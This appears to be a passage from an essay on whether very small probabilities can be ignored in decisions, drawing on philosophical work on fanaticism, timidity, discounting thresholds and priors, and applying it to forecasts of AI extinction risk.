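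Defenders can answer that the threshold is vague, like the boundary between short and tall, or that it depends on personal attitude. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled limit. It argues that an assumption behind expected utility theory fails when chances are small enough, but acknowledges that the limit remains a little arbitrary. It also objects that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes. The original case involves a stranger's promise of magic, which has little in common with a one-in-a-million estimate based on evidence about AI.

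A personal threshold is easier to accept for someone's own gambles than for a government's decisions about everyone's safety. Cibinel (2023) doubts that any precise rule for discounting small probabilities can work. He argues that every such rule, including tail discounting, either lets tiny chances dominate or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas make a related argument that proceeds in steps, each trading a small loss of probability for a huge gain.

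### Small risks add up

Ten thousand independent risks of one in 10,000 give about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Someone who ignores any risk below one in a thousand, and considers these risks one at a time, would ignore them all. Buffon's own example has the same flaw. A man who has a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each day, and ignores that risk every day, would never see a reason to write a will, even though he has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year.

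Smith and Monton reply that people should judge similar choices together. A driver would consider a lifetime of trips when deciding whether to wear a seatbelt. This is a good answer when one person makes all the choices, although someone still has to decide which choices are similar. An AI company might say that each new model has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but if the industry releases 50 such models, the total risk is about 1 in 400, which is above a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

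The reply that choices should be judged together is harder to defend when they belong to different people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defense systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid hits, although firing all the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. Judging the choices together solves this, but each operator's duty then depends on how many others exist, even if they are far away and act independently. On this view, an operator with the only system should not bother to fire it.

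Donors to AI safety are in a similar position. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.38% and a program would remove a thousandth of it. The chance that the program prevents extinction is about 1 in 263,000, so a donor who applies Buffon's threshold to that chance would ignore the program, even though it would save about 30,000 lives in expectation. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) observes that it is hard to find a view that rejects mainstream projects for the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he also thinks it is naive to prioritize preventing extinction no matter how small the chance of success.

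### Paying to keep a risk

Discounters can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose someone uses tail discounting with a threshold of 1%. They hold a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1 and a 2% chance of leading to a coin toss, in which they either win $1 or lose $1 million.

1. The overall chance of losing $1 million is 1%, so the holder ignores it and values the ticket at $1.
2. A dealer offers a free option. If the coin toss comes up, the holder may walk away with nothing instead.
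3. The holder knows they would walk away, because by then the chance of losing $1 million would be 50%.
4. Seen from the start, however, the option gives the ticket a 2% chance of paying nothing. Tail discounting removes only half of that, so the value falls to 99 cents.
5. The holder therefore pays the dealer half a cent to withdraw the option.

They have paid half a cent to keep a 1% chance of losing $1 million. They could avoid paying by resolving in advance never to walk away, but Kosonen considers that untenable because they would have to go through with a coin toss that no reasonable person would accept. Standard decision theory avoids this problem, so each side can accuse the other of being exploitable.

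The same reversal could happen with AI. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a thousand ignores the earlier forecast of 1 in 50,000 today. The last step in that forecast was a 2% chance that an AI's attempt to kill everyone would succeed. If such an attempt began, the same person would give up almost anything to reduce that 2% risk, but the easy precautions would no longer be available.

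### When a floor meets a threshold

A floor raises small probabilities and a threshold removes them, so it might seem that using both would cancel the errors. In fact the floor acts first, and the threshold then works on the wrong number. The table shows the expected deaths among 8 billion people when a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is one in a million and the reader uses a simple cut-off:

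| Reader ignores probabilities | No floor | Floor of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8,000 | 8 million |
| Below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 8,000 | 8 million |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 8 million |
| Below 0.1% | 0 | 8 million |
| Of 0.1% or less | 0 | 0 |
| Below 1% | 0 | 0 |

A reader who follows Buffon wants to ignore this risk, but the website shows 0.1%, ten times Buffon's threshold, so the reader counts 8 million expected deaths. A website with a floor of 0.1% prevents its readers from applying any lower threshold, such as one in 10,000 or one in a million, even if its designers have never thought about discounting.

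If the floor and the threshold are both 0.1%, whether a reader ignores an entry at the floor depends on whether they ignore probabilities "below 0.1%" or "of 0.1% or less". Under the second rule, they also ignore forecasters who carefully settled on exactly 0.1%. Even if the website labels the entry "0.1% or less", a reader with Buffon's threshold can't tell whether to ignore it.

Splitting the question makes the conflict worse. When the 1% risk is split into 100 scenarios, a reader who ignores probabilities below 0.1% counts no expected deaths if the system reports without a floor, but 800 million if it reports each scenario as at least 0.1%.

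### Should the forecast or the decision include the discount?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats probabilities and values as separate components of expected utility theory. A discounting threshold changes how a decision-maker combines them, but it isn't a reason to change the probabilities themselves. If people may choose their own thresholds, as Monton believes, a forecaster can't apply the right one for every reader.

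A reader can apply tail discounting only after listing and ranking all the outcomes of a choice. A forecaster answering one question about extinction doesn't know whether the reader thinks some futures are worse than extinction, or what else the reader might spend money on.

Replacing small probabilities with zero also discards information. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who do this become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. They would also refuse any bet on the excluded possibility, however good the odds. Under the standard rule for learning from evidence, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. This is a problem because, as Kosonen points out, Pascal should take the mugger more seriously after visiting the Seventh Dimension, where the mugger claims to come from.

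Someone could still defend rounding down in the forecast itself, on the grounds that forecasters know better than their readers how little evidence supports a tiny number. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes this kind of case, based on the limits of knowledge. A commenter on *Epsilon is not a probability, it's a cop-out* uses "epsilon" for any chance so small that explanations such as "I have gone insane" are more likely. For chances that small, the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion gives no useful information about the event, but a reader may still multiply either number by 8 billion. A forecasting system that never answers zero could also help a mugger, who only has to ask about a large enough payoff. The danger is greater if an AI agent acts on the answer before any person sees it.

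This is a good argument against publishing digits that nobody can justify. But reporting zero is even harder to justify, because it implies certainty. A forecaster who can't distinguish between probabilities below one in 10 million can report "under one in 10 million", which puts the expected deaths from extinction below 800. Readers who follow Buffon can then ignore the risk, while those who count every chance have an upper limit to work with. Developers can protect an AI agent from muggers by putting a probability threshold in its decision rule, where they can test and change the threshold without altering the forecasts that everyone else uses.

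## The case for counting every probability

Anyone who counts a 10% risk but ignores a one-in-a-million risk has to set a threshold somewhere between them. Beckstead and Thomas show that any threshold has drawbacks, as does having none.

### About 13,800 small steps

In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that chance, then 1,000 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only a thousandth, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

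The chance reaches one in a million much sooner. After n swaps it is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to one in a million when n is about 13,800. The exact numbers don't matter, as long as some larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance. There are three possible responses:

- **Fanaticism.** Accept every swap, and so give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
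- **Timidity.** Refuse at least one swap, however large the next prize is.
- **Giving up transitivity.** Say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate winning tomorrow's lottery.

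### What each response costs

Someone who gives up transitivity can prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. If they will pay a little to swap each option for one they prefer, a dealer can repeat the cycle until they run out of money. Beckstead and Thomas don't favor giving up transitivity, but they think their paradox is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously.

Timidity can mean rejecting what look like obvious improvements. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of running and saves 1,000 lives if it does. A timid person might refuse to exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving more lives, however many. The first improvement to the machine gives it, when it runs, a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. The second raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives and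 otherwise saves nobody, which is the gamble the timid person refused. They must therefore reject at least one of the improvements, even though each one, when the machine runs, usually saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that nobody can rationally neglect small probabilities, because doing so across many choices leads to unacceptable results. Suppose a million switches each pay $1, but one of them, nobody knows which, also kills everyone. A person who neglects one-in-a-million risks will flip them all. Judging the choices together, as Smith and Monton recommend, would stop this person.

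Fanatics have different problems. They value the St Petersburg game above every prize it can pay, so they would trade any winnings for another turn. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were fanatics, they would probably still spend nearly everything looking for it instead of building a utopia.

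### Putting a ceiling on value

The most common form of timidity limits how much an outcome can count. In expected utility theory, a decision-maker assigns each outcome a number called its utility and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. Utility need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. For example, if the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1 trillion), it rises almost proportionally at first but never reaches 1. The table shows how many lives saved for certain would be worth as much as a one-in-a-million chance of saving a larger number.

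| Lives saved if the chance comes off | Equivalent with no ceiling | Equivalent with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | About 7,900 |
| 10 trillion | 10 million | About 909,000 |
| 10 quadrillion | 10 billion | About 1 million |

This ceiling hardly affects a decision about people now alive, but it stops enormous future populations from outweighing everything else. If the formula used 10 billion instead of 1 trillion, the first row would fall to about 4,400, and it is hard to say which number the formula should use.

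Someone who is almost sure that there should be a ceiling may still act as if there were none. Suppose they give the ceiling a 99% chance of being correct and average the two theories' utilities, weighted by how likely they think each theory is. If both theories value the first few lives equally, the bottom row rises from 1 million to about 101 million, and it keeps rising without limit as the stakes grow. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this result. People can avoid this outcome by following only the theory they find most plausible, but they would then ignore every other theory they think might be true.

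### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Wilkinson, compares donating $2,000 to one of two charities. Donating to the first will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Wilkinson thinks the second donation is better, and that people who disagree have to accept a stranger conclusion.

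One of Wilkinson's objections is that a ceiling can make rankings depend on scale. With the 1-trillion ceiling, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion lives is better than saving 1,000 for certain, but if both numbers are a thousand times larger, the certain option is better. Wilkinson finds this inconsistent because the two choices have the same structure and each additional life is worth as much as the last. A timid person can keep the same rankings at every scale only by treating some tiny difference in probability as more important than any difference in the number of lives.

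Another objection to the ceiling is that it makes choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. Suppose the ceiling applies to all the good lives that ever exist, and other galaxies contain a quadrillion of them. The chance in the bottom row of the table is then worth about 910 million certain lives instead of 1 million. A funder would need to estimate alien populations before choosing a charity. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection, because lives in ancient Egypt would matter in the same way. A defender could apply the ceiling only to the difference a choice makes, but Beckstead and Thomas point to work that criticizes this too.

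### When the rest of the universe is uncertain

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and its opposite. He also thinks people with quite different attitudes should often make the same choice, because they are all uncertain about how much good the rest of the universe contains.

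His argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach at least one. Almost everyone agrees that the dominant option is better, including people who reject expected value.

Suppose one option saves a life for certain and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number. For any target number of good lives in the universe, saving one life makes the difference only if the universe would otherwise fall exactly one short. We know so little about life elsewhere that the chance of this might be one in 100 million. The long shot makes the difference if it succeeds and the universe would otherwise fall short by any amount up to the number of lives it saves. If there is a 50% chance of such a shortfall, the long shot has a one-in-two-million chance of making the difference, 50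 times the chance from saving one life. If the long shot also does at least as well at every other target, even a timid person should choose it.

This condition is demanding because it must hold even for very low targets that the universe almost certainly exceeds, so the uncertainty needs heavy tails. If it follows a Cauchy distribution, which has such tails, the long shot can dominate when the spread is at least the certain benefit divided by the long shot's probability. For a choice between surely saving 10,000 lives and a one-in-a-million long shot, that spread is 10 billion lives. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about inhabited planets is great enough to meet the condition for many gambles with probabilities down to one in a billion or lower. Someone who counts only people now alive can't use this argument, because they know there are about 8 billion.

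Wilkinson uses the same result against timid people. Suppose someone would choose the safe option if they knew everything about the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilization. If they are uncertain enough about how good life was there, stochastic dominance can require them to choose the long shot. Yet they know that after years of archaeology they would choose the safe option, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to wait for research when every possible result supports the same choice.

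### Russell's reply

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither the argument from distant events nor the Indus Valley argument persuasive, though he doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. If distant events never matter, adding the same distant gamble to two options should never change which is better, but Russell shows that this principle contradicts stochastic dominance.

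Gamble W is the St Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes instead of dollars. Gambles X and Y use the same coin flips as W, plus one extra flip. If the extra flip lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, their results are swapped. The table shows the results when the extra flip lands heads.

| First heads | W | X | Y | X and Y together | Two copies of W |
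|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Flip 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Flip 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

Overall, X has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven, always one fewer than W offers at the same probability. W is therefore better than X, and better than Y for the same reason. If distant events never mattered, W here and W in another galaxy would have to be better than X here and Y there, even though the two pairs always create the same number of lives.

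A weaker principle that covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell asks why anyone should believe the weaker principle if the full one is false, but leaves the question open.

He also shows that fanatics, like Wilkinson's timid person, predictably change their minds. Suppose a fanatic can play one of two independent St Petersburg games and chooses the one with slightly better prizes. Their prize will be finite, so once they know what it is, they will wish they could swap it for a play of the other game, which has infinite expected value.

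In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson responds that the premises of his argument from distant events can survive these objections. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett argues that some arguments for fanaticism threaten only the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics share the remaining problems. Russell's example of the two games supports Barrett's second claim. These contradictions require gambles with infinitely many outcomes, which AI policy decisions may never involve, so they weaken the general case for fanaticism more than they help us decide what to do about AI.

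### Two arguments that Tarsney examines

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025), Tarsney argues that nobody can reject fanaticism completely without giving up some very plausible principle. Suppose, for example, that someone would always rather save one more life for certain than raise the chance of saving billions by 0.1 percentage points. If they start out certain to save the billions, they will give up that chance 0.1 points at a time, gaining one certain life in each exchange. After 1,000 exchanges, they will save 1,000 lives and have no chance of saving the billions. If their preferences are transitive, they must think saving 1,000 lives is better than saving billions, even when both are certain.

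If they care less about small changes only when the probability is near zero, they avoid this problem but have no reason to ignore a project that lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%.

Tarsney's 2026 book also examines an argument for fanaticism that starts from each individual's prospects. The argument can be applied to extinction by imagining 8 billion people divided into a million groups of 8,000. One policy saves one randomly chosen group for certain, while everyone else dies. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, and otherwise everyone dies. Each person has the same chance of surviving under either policy. If only individuals' chances matter, the policies are equally good, and a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity is worth as much as saving 8,000 people for certain, which matches the expected-value calculation.

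Tarsney is not convinced, because the principles behind the argument contradict each other when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Many people would also reject the claim that only individuals' chances matter. The first policy leaves 8,000 survivors who might rebuild, while the second almost certainly ends human history.

### Pulling a weak estimate toward a prior

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should combine a rough expected-value estimate with a prior, meaning what they already believed about such projects, rather than take the estimate literally. He argued that they should give a weak estimate little weight.

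The funder described earlier can save 10,000 lives for certain or pay for the safety program. If the extinction risk is 0.1%, the estimate for the program is 800,000 lives saved.

1. From experience, the funder expects a project at this price to save about 1,000 lives, give or take a factor of about three. In base-10 logarithms, the prior is 3 with a spread of 0.5.
2. The estimate of 800,000 is 5.9 on the same scale. It could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so its spread is 2.
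3. If both uncertainties follow bell curves on this scale, each number's weight is one divided by the square of its spread. The prior gets a weight of 4 and the estimate 0.25, or one-seventeenth of the total.
4. The combined figure is 3 + 2.9/17, or 3.17, which is about 1,500 lives. The expected number is higher, about 2,800, because the uncertainty allows for some very large successes.

The funder should choose the health program. But if better research reduced the estimate's spread to 0.5, the prior and the estimate would have equal weight. The expected number would then rise to about 39,000 lives, and the safety program would be the better choice.

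The answer depends heavily on the prior. A funder who thinks a few projects do thousands of times more good than most would discount the estimate much less. Ordinary charities may also be a poor guide to projects to prevent extinction.

The same method can raise a probability, unlike the rounding down that Rethink Priorities describes, which can only lower one. If someone's prior for extinction is 1% and they see a weak argument for one in a million, they should end up somewhere between the two.

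A prior also has to leave some probability for rival claims. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to giving surprising high-stakes claims a substantial probability without new evidence, because people can almost always think of more such claims. Pascal's argument for believing in God has this problem, since other possible gods might reward different beliefs. This is a good objection to automatically giving AI extinction a probability of at least 1%, but not to a 1% forecast based on evidence about AI.

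### Which of these arguments matter for AI?

A person can worry about a 10% chance of extinction without being a fanatic. That probability exceeds every proposed threshold, and the lives of people now alive are enough to make it important. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is also far above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The philosophical dispute becomes important when probabilities are near one in a million, or when someone counts enormous future populations.

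People already guard against risks smaller than one in a million. An ordinary ten-mile drive in the United States carries a risk of death of very roughly one in ten million, and people still wear seatbelts. Going from 10% to one in a million takes about 11,500 of the devil's steps, and anyone who would ignore the lower risk whatever the stakes must refuse one of them. But the devil's prize grows as the probability falls, whereas extinction would kill the same 8 billion people in both cases, so the 10% risk is 100,000 times as important in expectation.

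A threshold also gives different answers depending on which probability it applies to. The donor who ignored a program to remove a thousandth of a 0.38% risk applied Buffon's threshold to the program's chance of success. If the donor instead applies tail discounting to the outcomes, with extinction as the worst, the 0.38% risk is well above the threshold, and the program keeps almost exactly its full value of about 30,000 lives.

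### One person's share of a joint effort

Together, many people can reduce a substantial risk even if each person's effect is tiny. Suppose 100,000 researchers, officials and donors could together halve the risk of extinction from AI.

| Risk of extinction | Chance that the joint effort prevents it | Average share per person | Expected lives saved per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
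| 0.38% | 1 in 526 | 1 in 53 million | 152 |
| One in a million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200 billion | 0.04 |

As with the asteroid defenses, applying Buffon's threshold to each person's share would stop everyone from contributing. In the top row, that would lose a 5% chance of saving humanity. People who discount small probabilities can avoid this by applying the threshold to the joint effort instead. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen argues that such people can still care about the distant future.

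Wilkinson responds similarly to Monton's objection that a human life is too short for long shots to pay off. Many people make moral decisions, he says, and if enough of them take such gambles, some will succeed. That works for separate gambles, but people who try to prevent extinction from AI are all betting on the same event. If the risk is one in a million, there is a 99.9999% chance that extinction would not happen even if nobody tried to prevent it. Recruiting more people doesn't change that, so the joint effort in the bottom row is itself a long shot.

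A society can still group that risk with others. If it faces 10,000 unrelated dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1%. Guarding against all of them can make sense without fanaticism if the protection against each is cheap.
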